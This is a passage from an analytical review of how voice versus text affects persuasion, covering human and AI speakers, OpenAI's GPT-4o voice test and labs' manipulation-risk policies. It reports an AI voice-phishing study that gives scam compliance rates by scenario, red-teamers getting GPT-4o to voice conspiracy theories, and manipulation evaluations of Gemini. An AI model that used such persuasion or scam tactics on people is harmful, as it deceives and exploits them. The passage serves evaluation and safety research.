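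An overall difference of zero does not refute role congruity theory either, because opposite effects on the two topics could cancel out. If male callers move people by 6 points on defence and 2 on aid, and female callers move them by 4 on both, each gender averages 4 points, even though male voices do better on defence and female voices on aid, as the theory predicts. Testing the theory therefore requires the results within each topic and position, and accounts of this experiment differ on those results.

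### The penalty for female voices

BYU's *The Sound of Persuasion*, an undated abstract on the lab's website, describes "important penalties" for female-sounding voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, and no such penalties for male-sounding ones. A conference abstract by Preece, in *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI*, has the same wording. Both report no aggregate effect of the voice's gender.

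Coverage of the published paper has a different emphasis. Dolan first reports that the study found no voice effect, then describes the differences between topics and between male and female listeners. Век mentions the penalty but describes it as a small one that appeared in an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs further testing. The overall result is therefore more reliable than the penalty, which is best treated as a hypothesis for another experiment.

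There are reasons for that caution besides the size of the subgroups. The caller always took the opposite side, so the people who heard a case for more defence spending were those who had been against it. Male and female voices arguing the same position can be compared fairly, because the researchers randomised the voice. Comparing the penalty on one position with the penalty on another is less reliable, because the listeners differ too. Also, finding a significant penalty for female voices and a non-significant one for male voices doesn't establish that the two penalties differ. Establishing that requires testing the difference directly, which needs far more people.

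### How large an effect could the study have missed?

The abstracts and Век describe the results without estimates or intervals, but the sample size gives a rough idea of their precision. With 2,150 people hearing each kind of voice, the standard error of the difference between the two voices is √(2/2,150), or about 0.031 standard deviations of the attitude score. The table shows the same calculation for smaller parts of the sample, assuming groups of equal size.

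| Comparison | People per group | 95% margin of error (SD) | Difference with an 80% chance of detection (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male v. female voice, all calls | 2,150 | ±0.06 | 0.09 |
| Male v. female voice, one topic | 1,075 | ±0.08 | 0.12 |
| Male v. female voice, one position on one topic | about 540 | ±0.12 | 0.17 |
| Voice effect on defence v. voice effect on aid | 1,075 (four groups) | ±0.12 | 0.17 |

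Adjusting for people's answers before the call would make the estimates more precise. If answers before and after the call had a correlation of 0.7, all these figures would shrink by nearly 30 per cent.

If the measured difference was close to zero, the experiment rules out an overall voice effect near 0.3 standard deviations, which is how much more persuasive falling intonation made strong arguments in the studies of human voices. It also rules out an effect as large as the one Guo and colleagues found in debt collection, where the female voice's advantage was equivalent to about 0.14 standard deviations.

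These limits also constrain the penalty. If female voices did worse only on mismatched positions, which made up half the calls, the overall difference would be half the penalty. An overall difference of zero, with a margin of 0.06, therefore allows a penalty of at most about 0.12, which is also about the smallest that the experiment had a good chance of detecting. So the penalty could be real, but it would have to be small, as Век describes it.

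A difference of 0.06 standard deviations could still matter to a campaign. If a call moves the average person by 0.2 standard deviations, choosing the more persuasive voice would increase that effect by 30%, and changing a synthetic voice costs almost nothing.

The number of voices matters as well as the number of people. Most of the experiments on human speech used one speaker each, so 14 voices is an improvement. But there are probably only about seven of each gender, and some voices will be more persuasive than others for reasons unrelated to gender. If voices differ in persuasiveness by a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error for the overall comparison rises from 0.031 to about 0.04, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.11 or more. In another project at the same lab, BYU's *LLM Voice Pilot*, people rate how persuasive, competent and warm they find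 voices of different genders, ethnicities and accents. Such ratings could help researchers choose male and female voices that sound equally confident.

Gender could also matter only in combination with tone, as Jia and colleagues found in sales calls. The political caller's gender might have made a difference if the voices had sounded stern or hesitant.

The implications for human speakers are less clear. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, although the caller did not say so during the call. They may have treated the caller's gender as a setting someone had chosen, with no bearing on what it knew about defence. Dolan cites a 2019 study in which people applied gender stereotypes to chatbots, but it measured their satisfaction with the conversation. Someone could prefer talking to a female-sounding chatbot about one subject and a male-sounding one about another,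 and still be equally persuaded by both.

### Candidates with lower voices

Research on elections seems to contradict the finding that voice made so little difference. Researchers typically record someone asking for votes, edit the recording to make a higher and a lower version, and ask listeners which "candidate" they prefer. The lower voice usually wins. When Anderson and Klofstad had students choose between women running for a school board or parent-teacher association, the deeper voice received about 70 per cent of the votes, according to Scientific American's *Deeper-Voiced Women Have Election Advantage*. Those roles are stereotypically feminine, so a simple version of role congruity theory would not have predicted an advantage for the more masculine voice.

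Real elections show a similar pattern. According to Scientific American's *Deep Voice Gives Politicians Electoral Boost*, candidates with lower voices were more likely to win in the 2012 US House races, but a higher voice was an advantage against a female opponent. This was not a randomised experiment, so candidates with low voices may also differ from the others in age, experience or party.

Cinar and Kıbrıs (2023), in *Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences*, review this research and describe two findings that complicate it. Klofstad and Anderson found no correlation between politicians' voice pitch and their leadership ability, so pitch seems to be a poor way for voters to judge ability. Klofstad also found that older, well-educated and politically engaged voters had the strongest preference for low voices. Under the ELM, a simple cue should influence engaged people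 less. However, a recording that only asks for votes contains no arguments, so even the most attentive listener has little besides the voice to judge.

### How much policy is a low voice worth?

In an online experiment in Turkey, Cinar and Kıbrıs gave listeners policy information as well as voices. Participants chose between two candidates who each promised a yearly amount of spending per person, on health for some participants and on education for others. The promises ranged from 10,000 lira (about $1,450 at the time) down to 9,000 in steps of 200. Most Turks wanted more spending on both, so the higher promise was more attractive.

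The same person voiced both candidates in each pair. The researchers recorded three women and three men and edited each recording into a higher and a lower version about 40 hertz apart, which was enough to make them sound like different people. Each participant heard candidates of only one gender.

When the promises were identical, participants tended to choose the lower voice, more so between men than between women. They also saw lower-voiced candidates as more competent and more trustworthy. Cinar and Kıbrıs then asked how much more a higher-voiced candidate would have to promise to make up for the disadvantage. They call this amount the *persistence* of the bias. If *U* is how much a voter likes a candidate, *p* is the policy and *v* is the pitch, then

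persistence = Δ*p*/Δ*v* = (∂*U*/∂*v*) / (∂*U*/∂*p*)

The fraction divides how much a unit of pitch matters to the voter by how much an extra lira of spending matters. Economists call this a marginal rate of substitution. It expresses the effect of a voice in lira, which puts delivery and content on the same scale. If a voter is indifferent between a low voice promising 9,600 lira and a high voice promising 10,000, the low voice is worth 400 lira to her.

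Persistence was about five times as high for women as for men, although the preference for low voices was weaker between women. In the formula, persistence rises when pitch matters more or policy matters less. Since pitch mattered less between women, participants must have been more than five times as responsive to policy differences between men as between women. They did respond strongly to small differences between men's promises, but not to small differences between women's.

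Most of this gender gap therefore comes from how voters responded to the promises rather than from the voices. Cinar and Kıbrıs suggest that voters take men's policy declarations more seriously. The figure of five is also less certain than it looks. If voters barely responded to women's promises, the ratio has a small divisor, and a slightly different sample could have produced three or ten.

This experiment also doesn't vary argument quality. A promise of 10,000 lira is more attractive than one of 9,600, but neither candidate gives a reason why the money would be well spent. In Areni and Lutz's terms, the promises differ in valence, not strength. The experiment measures the effect of a low voice against the attractiveness of a promise, which may not show how much better an argument has to be to overcome that effect.

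### Choosing a candidate and changing one's mind

The preference for low-voiced candidates can be reconciled with the absence of a gender effect in the phone calls, partly because the two kinds of experiment changed different things. The election experiments compared high and low versions of one person's voice, while the phone calls compared men's voices with women's. Men's voices typically range from 85 to 180 hertz and women's from 165 to 255, according to American Scientist's *How Voice Pitch Influences Our Choice of Leaders*. If a lower pitch were always more persuasive, the male callers should have had an advantage. Perhaps listeners judge whether a voice is low by comparing it with others of the same gender.

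Voters have to predict whether a candidate will be competent and keep her promises, so it makes some sense for them to look for clues in how she sounds, even if pitch is a poor one. Listeners don't need to make that prediction about a caller who argues about the defence budget, because she won't be managing it. Her arguments would be just as good or bad in another voice, and a listener can accept them without trusting her.

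Choosing between two options also turns small preferences into large majorities. Suppose listeners rate two otherwise identical candidates from 0 to 100, and the lower voice scores 2 points higher on average. Because the candidates are so similar, the gap between each listener's two ratings varies little, with a standard deviation of 4 points. About 69 per cent of listeners will then prefer the lower voice, close to the result for the school board. Now suppose a voice moves opinion on defence spending by the same 2 points. People disagree much more about defence, and if their scores have a standard deviation of 25, the effect is only 0.08 standard deviations. Busby's experiment, with 4,300 people, would have had slightly less than an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

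## The same message heard or read

Busby's callers all spoke, so the experiment could not show how well their arguments would have worked in writing. Replacing a recording with its transcript removes the voice's tone, speed, and apparent age and gender at once. It also lets people take in the message at their own pace. Chaiken and the psychologist Alice Eagly studied both changes in papers from 1976 and 1983.

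### Easy and difficult messages

Reviewers between 1935 and 1969 generally concluded that speech persuades better than print. Chaiken (1975), in the master's thesis *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, found the evidence for this weak. Several studies favoured speech, often by margins that could have been chance, and a few slightly favoured print. Eagly supervised the thesis, which reports what appears to be the experiment that Chaiken and Eagly published in 1976.

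Students at the University of Massachusetts believed they were evaluating a law school's training programme. They read about a company that had not paid its workers a Christmas bonus, and then received a law student's case for the company as a transcript, an audio recording or a video. The case had an easy version, with about 20 words per sentence, and a difficult version, with about 30 words per sentence and "wage accretion" in place of "wage increase". Both versions gave the same three arguments, so they differed in difficulty but not in argument quality.

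The table gives the results for 252 students. Opinion change is measured on a 15-point scale, relative to 47 students who read the background to the dispute but not the law student's case.

| Format | Opinion change, easy message | Opinion change, difficult message | Arguments recalled, both messages (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 2.94 | 4.73 | 2.37 |
| Audio | 3.75 | 2.32 | 1.98 |
| Video | 4.78 | 3.02 | 1.92 |

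Video did best with the easy message and text with the difficult one, and format and difficulty interacted strongly (*p* < .001). But when Chaiken compared formats in pairs at a strict threshold (*p* < .01), the only significant difference at either level of difficulty was text's advantage over audio for the difficult message. The evidence that listening beats reading for an easy message is much weaker, because with 42 people in each group, audio's lead of 0.8 points could easily be chance.

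Chaiken explained the results with William McGuire's model, in which people must first take a message in (reception) and then accept it (yielding):

chance of opinion change = chance of reception × chance of yielding

Readers can reread a hard sentence or look ahead to see where it leads, while listeners have to keep up with the speaker. Listeners also hear the speaker's voice, which can make them more or less willing to accept the argument. Suppose 90 per cent of people understand an easy message in either format, and that 50 per cent of those readers and 60 per cent of those listeners accept it. Listening then persuades 54 per cent of people and reading 45 per cent. If 80 per cent of readers but only 50 per cent of listeners understand a difficult message, and the acceptance rates stay the same, reading persuades 40 per cent and listening 30 per cent.

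The thesis supports the reception half of this explanation better than the yielding half. Readers remembered more, and comprehension fell mainly when students heard or watched the difficult version. But students thought the law student more professional when they read his case than when they heard or saw him, which is the opposite of what the theory suggested. The number of counterarguments they listed did not depend on the format. Students also found the difficult recordings unpleasant, and pleasantness predicted opinion change about as well as memory did, so a voice that is hard to follow may persuade fewer people because it annoys them as well as confuses them.

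Readers had seven minutes, the length of the recordings, to read about 955 words. At a typical silent reading speed of 240 words a minute, that left about three minutes to reread the hard parts. Someone skimming a chatbot's answer on a phone may not reread anything, and someone talking to a voice assistant can ask it to repeat or simplify a point. The gap between hearing and reading could well be smaller with today's AI systems than it was with a tape.

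If its arguments are weak, however, a difficult message might persuade listeners more than readers, because the ELM predicts that rereading helps strong arguments and hurts weak ones. Fast speech likewise made weak arguments more persuasive in Moore and colleagues' 1986 study. The Christmas bonus experiment used only one set of arguments, so it could not test this.

The study also tested vocal confidence by having an amateur actor deliver each recording in either a confident or a doubtful manner, and students clearly noticed the difference. Across audio and video, the confident delivery changed opinions by 0.6 points more than the doubtful one, which was not a significant difference. In audio alone the gap was about 1 point, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. This is close to what falling intonation added to strong arguments in the experiments by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, but with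 42 people per group it could be due to chance. For the difficult message, reading instead of listening made a larger difference of 2.4 points, so the channel may matter more than how confident the speaker sounds when the material is hard.

### Speakers who stand out

Chaiken and Eagly (1983) varied how likeable the communicator was. *Vividness, Social Presence, and Persuasion* (Skalski and Tamborini, 2005) reports that a likeable communicator was more persuasive in audio and video than in print, while an unlikeable one was more persuasive in print. Chaiken and Eagly concluded that hearing or seeing a speaker makes people more aware of the speaker, so the speaker's qualities influence them more.

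The voice did not have to be pleasant for this to happen. Skalski and Tamborini adapted the procedure for a study of screen size, and their students first read an interview in which the speaker praised or criticised their university. Hearing him would then amplify an impression they had already formed. A voice can apparently affect persuasion just by keeping the speaker in people's minds during the argument.

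Comparing audio with print is the best test of voice, because video adds a face, but accounts of the 1983 results disagree on whether audio worked like print or like video. Stiff and Mongeau's (2016) textbook chapter, *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, groups audio with print and reports that likeable sources did best on video. Another experiment, *Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics*, fits the account that groups audio with video. Female students heard or read an advertisement for a mobile phone, and the source's likability mattered more to those who heard it, while expertise mattered more to those who read it. If this holds generally, putting a message in writing weakens the influence of the speaker's likability but strengthens that of their expertise. An AI system's friendliness might then count for more aloud, and its apparent expertise for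 more on a screen.

Skalski and Tamborini point out that Chaiken and Eagly never measured how aware people were of the speaker, so the explanation is inferred from people's opinions. Chaiken and Eagly's topic was also only moderately involving, so the effect might shrink or disappear among people who cared more. In *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* (1983), people with little involvement judged a discussion quickly and superficially, while highly involved people responded to the arguments regardless of which speaker was more visible.

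Stiff and Mongeau describe a 2008 study by Braverman in which informational messages worked better in writing and personal testimonials worked better aloud. Information is easier to check in writing, and a speaker's voice adds emotion to a testimonial.

### A synthetic voice that stresses the right words

Skalski and Tamborini criticize "modality" as a coarse category because a 10-inch screen and a 50-inch one both count as video. Similarly, a flat synthetic voice and an expressive one both count as audio. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025), a University of Amsterdam experiment, therefore compared text with two different voices. The 212 participants interacted with an agent that recommended a camera. One voice was standard, and the other adjusted its prosody to what the user already knew, much as a human speaker stresses the words that carry new information.

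The fitted voice produced a more favourable attitude towards the brand than text did. Participants also found it more human and felt that it spoke to them more personally, and the statistical analysis linked these impressions to the change in attitude. Synthetic speech may have to reach a certain quality before it persuades better than text, which could explain why earlier comparisons of text and voice agents gave mixed results.

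However, the fitted voice differs from text in both channel and prosody, so only a comparison between the two voices isolates prosody. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between the voices only if it was nearly half a standard deviation or larger. As with the shopping assistants, the link between people's impressions of the agent and their attitudes is only a correlation.

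### Scam calls heard and read

Synthetic voices have since become much harder to tell from human ones. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), 4,100 American adults judged recordings or transcripts of scam calls made by six AI voice systems and by human callers. They rated some of the AI voices as highly as the human ones or slightly higher.

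Overall, 16.5 per cent of participants said they would or might comply with the caller's request. The figure reached 36 per cent for calls about a relative in distress. Participants had no money at stake in the survey, and the figures count "unsure" as compliance, so they are a poor guide to how many people would fall for a real call. They are more useful for comparing one kind of call with another.

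Both listeners and readers rated scam calls lower than harmless ones, which suggests that the content made people suspicious. Participants recognised an AI caller more often from a recording (70.3 per cent of the time) than from a transcript (53.0 per cent). But they also recognised human voices as human only 24.3 to 45.8 per cent of the time, so they seem to have been inclined to suspect AI when they heard any caller. A direct test of the voice's effect on compliance would compare recordings with transcripts of the same calls.

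In this study, the best predictor of compliance was how persuasive participants found the caller, whether or not they took it for a human. This doesn't show that the script matters more than the voice, since a caller can seem persuasive because of what it says, how it sounds or both. The invented figures below describe two scripts, each in two voices, in two possible worlds.

| Call | Rated persuasiveness | Compliance if only the voice matters | Compliance if only the script matters |
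|---|---|---|---|
| Script A, plain voice | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| Script A, warm voice | 3 | 20% | 10% |
| Script B, plain voice | 3 | 10% | 20% |
| Script B, warm voice | 4 | 20% | 20% |

The correlation between rated persuasiveness and compliance is 0.71 in both worlds, so it cannot show whether the script or the voice was responsible. The ratings may also partly reflect decisions people had already made.

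Better evidence about the script comes from comparing scenarios that used the same AI voices. The odds of compliance were about three times as high for a donation appeal as for an impersonal call about an account. The script clearly matters a lot, but the voice may still matter too. Which one looks more important also depends on what the researchers chose to vary. An experiment with very different scripts and uniformly good voices will make the script look more important, while one with similar scripts and a mix of good and terrible voices would do the opposite.

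The scenario with the highest compliance, 36.1 per cent, combined a cloned voice with an emotional story. Either the voice or the story could have produced that result, or it may have taken both. A donation appeal in an ordinary human voice reached 32.6 per cent, so high compliance did not require a clone. The 37 experimental conditions averaged about 110 people each, so the difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance. Separating the effects of the voice and the story would require testing the same emotional story and an unemotional request, each in both a cloned and an ordinary voice.

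### A month of conversation

Most of these experiments measured the effect of a single message or a short exchange, but many people talk to the same AI system every day. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an engaging one. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Unlike OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's voice, the trial did not try to change anyone's opinion, so it is relevant to persuasion mainly for showing how long people kept talking.

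People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day chatting by text, 5.56 talking to the neutral voice and 6.16 talking to the engaging voice. Over four weeks, they spent about 50 minutes more with the engaging voice than with text. An AI system trying to persuade someone could use that time to make more arguments. The difference in minutes exaggerates this advantage, though, because hearing an answer usually takes longer than reading it.

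The two voices differed in their words as well as their sound. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, gives the instructions for each: the engaging voice was to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and reflect the user's emotions, and the neutral one was to be formal, concise and distant. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this changed the content of the replies. The text group used ChatGPT's default behaviour, so the trial in effect compared three chatbots with different instructions, not just text and two voices.

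After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found that both voice groups ended the month less lonely and less dependent on it than the text group. These advantages faded with heavier use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than heavy users who typed.

The adjustment makes these results harder to interpret, because the voice itself affected how long people talked. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was unusually keen, whereas someone who talked to the engaging voice for six minutes was about average. The adjusted comparison is therefore between different kinds of people, even though people were originally assigned at random.

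*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports on the same trial. After a month, people had become more willing to discuss personal matters with an AI and less willing to do so with a human, but only when their conversations with ChatGPT were personal. The researchers had randomised the topic, so this is good evidence that it mattered. They treated the choice between text and voice as a separate question.

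The shorter experiments show that preferences can change even when people hear no voice. People exchanged text messages about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had chatted with the AI wanted an AI for the next such conversation, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had chatted with a stranger. But the AI's task was to be supportive, not to argue that people should confide in AI, so people formed this preference through experience rather than by weighing reasons.

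### Debates that students chose to speak or type

In a conversation, what the listener says can also differ between speech and text. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between 203 business students and an AI that always took the opposite side. The students chose whether to speak or type. When they spoke, they used about 263 more words and repeated themselves more, but they also covered a wider range of ideas, even when length was adjusted for. They tended to refine a few points when they typed.

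Because students chose the format, these differences may not be effects of speaking. Of the 203 students, 186 used both formats, and the analysis compared each student's spoken debates with their typed ones. This rules out stable differences between students, such as talkativeness, but not reasons that change from week to week. For example, a student with plenty to say about Netflix might choose to speak in that debate and type in one about a company that interests her less.

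The system chose the gender of its voice at random, and the voice's gender made no difference to any outcome. That agrees with the overall result of Busby's phone calls, but Jain and Wang measured what students said, not whether the AI changed their minds. Students who raised a wide range of ideas may have been exploring their own side of the case rather than thinking carefully about the AI's arguments.

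These differences still matter for comparing voice with text. *How Communication Mediums Shape the Message* (2016) argues more generally that the way people communicate changes the words they use. An AI system replies to those words, so people who speak to it may get different arguments than people who type, even with the same model and instructions. An experimenter could keep the words the same by giving readers the transcript of a spoken conversation, but they would be reading someone else's argument instead of having their own.

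### Why a voice effect may not carry over to text

Whether a voice effect persists in writing should depend on its cause. If speech is more or less persuasive because listeners cannot keep up, the effect should mostly disappear when they can read at their own speed. For example, Guyer and colleagues found that scrutiny declined at 202 words a minute, but this provides little evidence about readers, who can pause mid-paragraph.

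An effect that depends on an impression of the speaker is more likely to carry over from speech to text, because words can create impressions too. The participants in Chaiken's 1980 experiments read their messages, and the communicator's likeability still swayed the uninvolved ones. A system can also write with certainty or hedge heavily, and text has other cues, such as length and formatting. But the same impression may not have the same effect in text as in speech. *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality* compared powerful and powerless ways of speaking in print, audio and audiovisual form. The format changed how much the style affected people's attitudes to the recommendation, but not how it affected their opinion of the speaker. Hesitant wording could therefore lower people's opinion of the speaker equally in print and audio but reduce their agreement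 by different amounts.

In the experiments at moderate elaboration, falling intonation seems to have made people pay more attention to the arguments. This effect is harder to compare with text, because text has no direct equivalent of intonation and readers may start from a different level of attention. A confident voice also seems to bias careful listeners, and adding a group who read a transcript to the detergent experiment would be a useful test of this. Careful listeners who hear the confident voice should have more favourable thoughts than equally careful readers, and those who hear a doubtful voice should have less favourable ones.

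In Chaiken's thesis, audio was 0.8 points more persuasive than text for the easy message but 2.4 points less persuasive for the difficult one, so researchers cannot correct a text-only result by assuming that a voice always adds something. A written test of an AI system's dense case for pension reform could therefore overestimate the effect of the same script over the phone, while a written test of a simple personal story could underestimate the effect of hearing it.

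## OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's voice

In 2024, OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o was in writing and aloud before widely releasing the model's voice mode. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model, describes the tests. Unlike the system behind Busby's phone calls, the voice mode uses a single neural network that takes in and produces sound, so GPT-4o generates the tone of a reply along with its words.

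At the time, OpenAI rated each new model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including persuasion. It would release a model only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as low for voice and medium for text.

### Clips and conversations

More than 3,800 people took part in the voice test. They listened to an audio clip or had a spoken conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human as the speaker. OpenAI measured the effect on their hypothetical party preferences immediately and again a week later. Participants lived in US states where three election forecasters all considered the Senate race fairly safe for one party, presumably to keep the study from affecting a close race.

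| Speaker and format | Immediate effect | Effect one week later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conversation | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Human, conversation | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| GPT-4o, audio clip | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Human, audio clip | 7.82% | 1.19% |

GPT-4o's conversations had 65 per cent of the immediate effect of human conversations (5.74 ÷ 8.85), and its clips had 78 per cent of the immediate effect of human clips (6.08 ÷ 7.82). OpenAI concluded that the voice was not more persuasive than a human.

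These ratios are imprecise. Suppose the four groups had about 950 people each, and the effects are percentage-point changes in the share of people who preferred a party. The margin of error for the difference between two groups would then be up to about 4.5 points. GPT-4o trailed the human speakers by 3.1 points in conversation and 1.7 points in clips, so both gaps could be due to chance, and GPT-4o might have been slightly more persuasive. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow the margin, but probably not enough to rule out chance.

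Humans did 1.0 point better in conversation than in clips, while GPT-4o did 0.3 points worse. The margin of error for that contrast is about 6 points, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4o was bad at conversation.

The ratios also depend on how persuasive the human speakers were, and OpenAI does not describe their skill or experience. A trained canvasser would have been much harder to match than someone who had never argued about politics with a stranger.

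### A week later

The average effect across the four groups fell from 7.1 to 0.8 after a week. None of the four later effects is large enough to distinguish from zero in groups of this size, and the negative figure for GPT-4o's clips is probably noise. OpenAI played participants recordings supporting the opposing view only after the second survey, so those recordings did not cause the decline.

Under the ELM, the rapid decline might suggest that listeners had relied on simple cues instead of careful thought. But party preferences are fairly stable, so a few minutes of argument may not shift them for long even if people listen carefully. The human speakers' effects faded too, so the decline isn't evidence of anything specific to a synthetic voice.

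A short-lived effect can still matter if people act on it quickly, such as by voting the next day or donating during the call. If the effect of GPT-4o's conversations shrank by the same proportion each day, it halved about every two and a half days and was still about 4.3 points the day after the conversation. OpenAI measured the effect only twice, so the actual pattern could be quite different.

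### Why the two ratings are not comparable

OpenAI rated GPT-4o low for voice and medium for text, but it measured different opinions in the two tests, so the ratings do not show that GPT-4o was more persuasive in writing. The text test compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional human writers, and measured opinions on political issues such as abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. The voice test measured party preferences. If any given argument moves opinion on the minimum wage twice as far as it moves party preference, a voice that shifts party preference by 5 points is more persuasive than an article that shifts opinion on the minimum wage by 6.

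The overall results for text and voice were also more alike than their risk ratings suggest. In aggregate, GPT-4o's text was no more persuasive than the human articles, and its voice was no more persuasive than the human speakers. The text marginally crossed into medium risk, and OpenAI notes that it beat the human articles in three of twelve comparisons. If "beat" means only that its average effect was larger, a model exactly as persuasive as the human writers would be expected to win about six.

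Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, points out that the system card reports mixed findings on text and voice under a single medium rating for persuasion. Someone who sees only that rating can't tell that OpenAI rated the voice lower and tested it on a different outcome.

### Which voice did people hear?

OpenAI's account of the persuasion test does not name the voice GPT-4o used. It reports no comparison of tones, apparent ages or genders, so the test cannot show whether another voice would have been more persuasive.

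The comparison with humans also cannot isolate the effect of delivery, because the speaker, the words and the way of speaking all changed together. GPT-4o may have been less persuasive because its arguments were worse or because it sounded less convincing, or better arguments may have partly made up for poor delivery. Some participants may also have discounted what they heard because they recognised an AI. To separate the effect of the words from that of delivery, OpenAI would at least have needed a human to read GPT-4o's scripts.

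OpenAI did vary voices in another part of its safety testing, which checked whether GPT-4o worked equally well for people with different accents. It played the model questions in 27 human voices from many countries and in three of its own system voices. GPT-4o always answered in the same voice, called "shimmer". Because only the user's voice varied, the test can't show how the AI's voice affects persuasion.

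For most of its other audio tests, OpenAI scored only a transcript of what GPT-4o said. This is reasonable for checking whether an answer is correct or a refusal is appropriate, but it cannot show the effect of vocal delivery, because the transcript is the same whether the model sounds bored or urgent.

OpenAI asked more than 100 outside testers to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4o, and some got it to repeat false information and conspiracy theories aloud. They worried that such claims might be more persuasive in speech than in text, especially if users told the model to speak emotively or emphatically. OpenAI responded by pointing to the persuasion tests and the voice's low risk rating. Those results don't answer the concern, because OpenAI reports no comparison of emphatic and plain speech. The Mandarin shopping experiment suggests that a result for one style of voice may not apply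 to another.

OpenAI allowed GPT-4o to speak only in preset voices created with actors, and used software to block any other. This reduces the risk of impersonation and prevents a caller from cloning the listener's voice, but the tone can still vary within a preset voice. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI treated delivery as a possible source of harm, restricting erotic and violent speech partly because it might be "more evocative or harmful" than the same material in text.

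### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks for which it systematically tests new models. Its revised risk policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets five criteria for including a capability. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to harm. The harm must be potentially severe, beyond what existing tools could already cause, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

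OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems it poses need society-wide solutions. It also dropped the low and medium ratings because they had not affected how it applied the policy in practice. GPT-4o's two persuasion ratings therefore come from a scale OpenAI no longer uses.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced the change and said it would instead rely on its rules for how models should behave, restrict the use of its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigate misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company would no longer assess models for the risk of persuasion or manipulation before releasing them.

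Severity seems to be a bigger obstacle to including persuasion than measurement, since OpenAI had already run experiments and set thresholds for GPT-4o. By its own definition, OpenAI has a reasonable case for leaving persuasion out, because it is hard to connect thousands of deaths with a conversation that shifts party preferences by 6 points and has little effect a week later. But that case rests partly on results from a 2024 model, and a brief change of mind at election time can have effects that last for years.

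In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new policy, Zvi Mowshowitz found the argument unconvincing. He agreed that society needs to respond to AI persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from addressing it too. He also recalled that the first version of the policy had a "critical" threshold for a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A company that stops measuring persuasion can hardly know how close its models are to such a threshold.

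The disagreement is largely about whether monitoring after release can replace experiments before it. Monitoring can reveal that someone is using a model to run a propaganda campaign, which no laboratory test can do. It is much worse at showing how many people the campaign persuaded, because the company doesn't know what the audience thought beforehand and has no comparable group that the campaign didn't reach. It is also unlikely to show whether one preset voice is more persuasive than another, because users choose their own voices.

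Legal requirements have since brought the subject back into OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, a category that covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated attempts to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI defines tiers of increasing capability for the other three risks (cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

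### Tests at other organisations

In September 2025, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction by adding harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it sets a critical capability level (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this level when it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, still includes manipulation.

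Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro was better at manipulating people than material that did not involve generative AI. It was not significantly better than earlier models and did not reach the critical level.

This result came from typed conversations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants chatted with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, finance or health for at least five turns, while a control group read cards that favoured one side. The researchers measured changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100, then asked people to act on their views, including by committing money.

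They also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, and found that this did not consistently predict how well it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, explains that the team counted the tactics in transcripts. If the conversations had been spoken, the count would have missed a threatening or soothing tone, but the measures of belief and behaviour could still have captured any effect it had on the listener. Those measures would therefore be easier to apply to speech than the count of tactics.

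Results also differed between subjects and countries, so OpenAI's single voice test of American party preferences may not generalise. King writes that Google DeepMind will next study how "audio, video, and image inputs" affect manipulation. If "inputs" means what users send to the model, the research could show whether an AI manipulates people differently after hearing them speak, but not necessarily whether people are easier to manipulate when the AI speaks.

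Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 includes harmful manipulation among the risks the company assesses, with a tiered system for evaluating what its models can do. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, contributed to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which studied written conversation.

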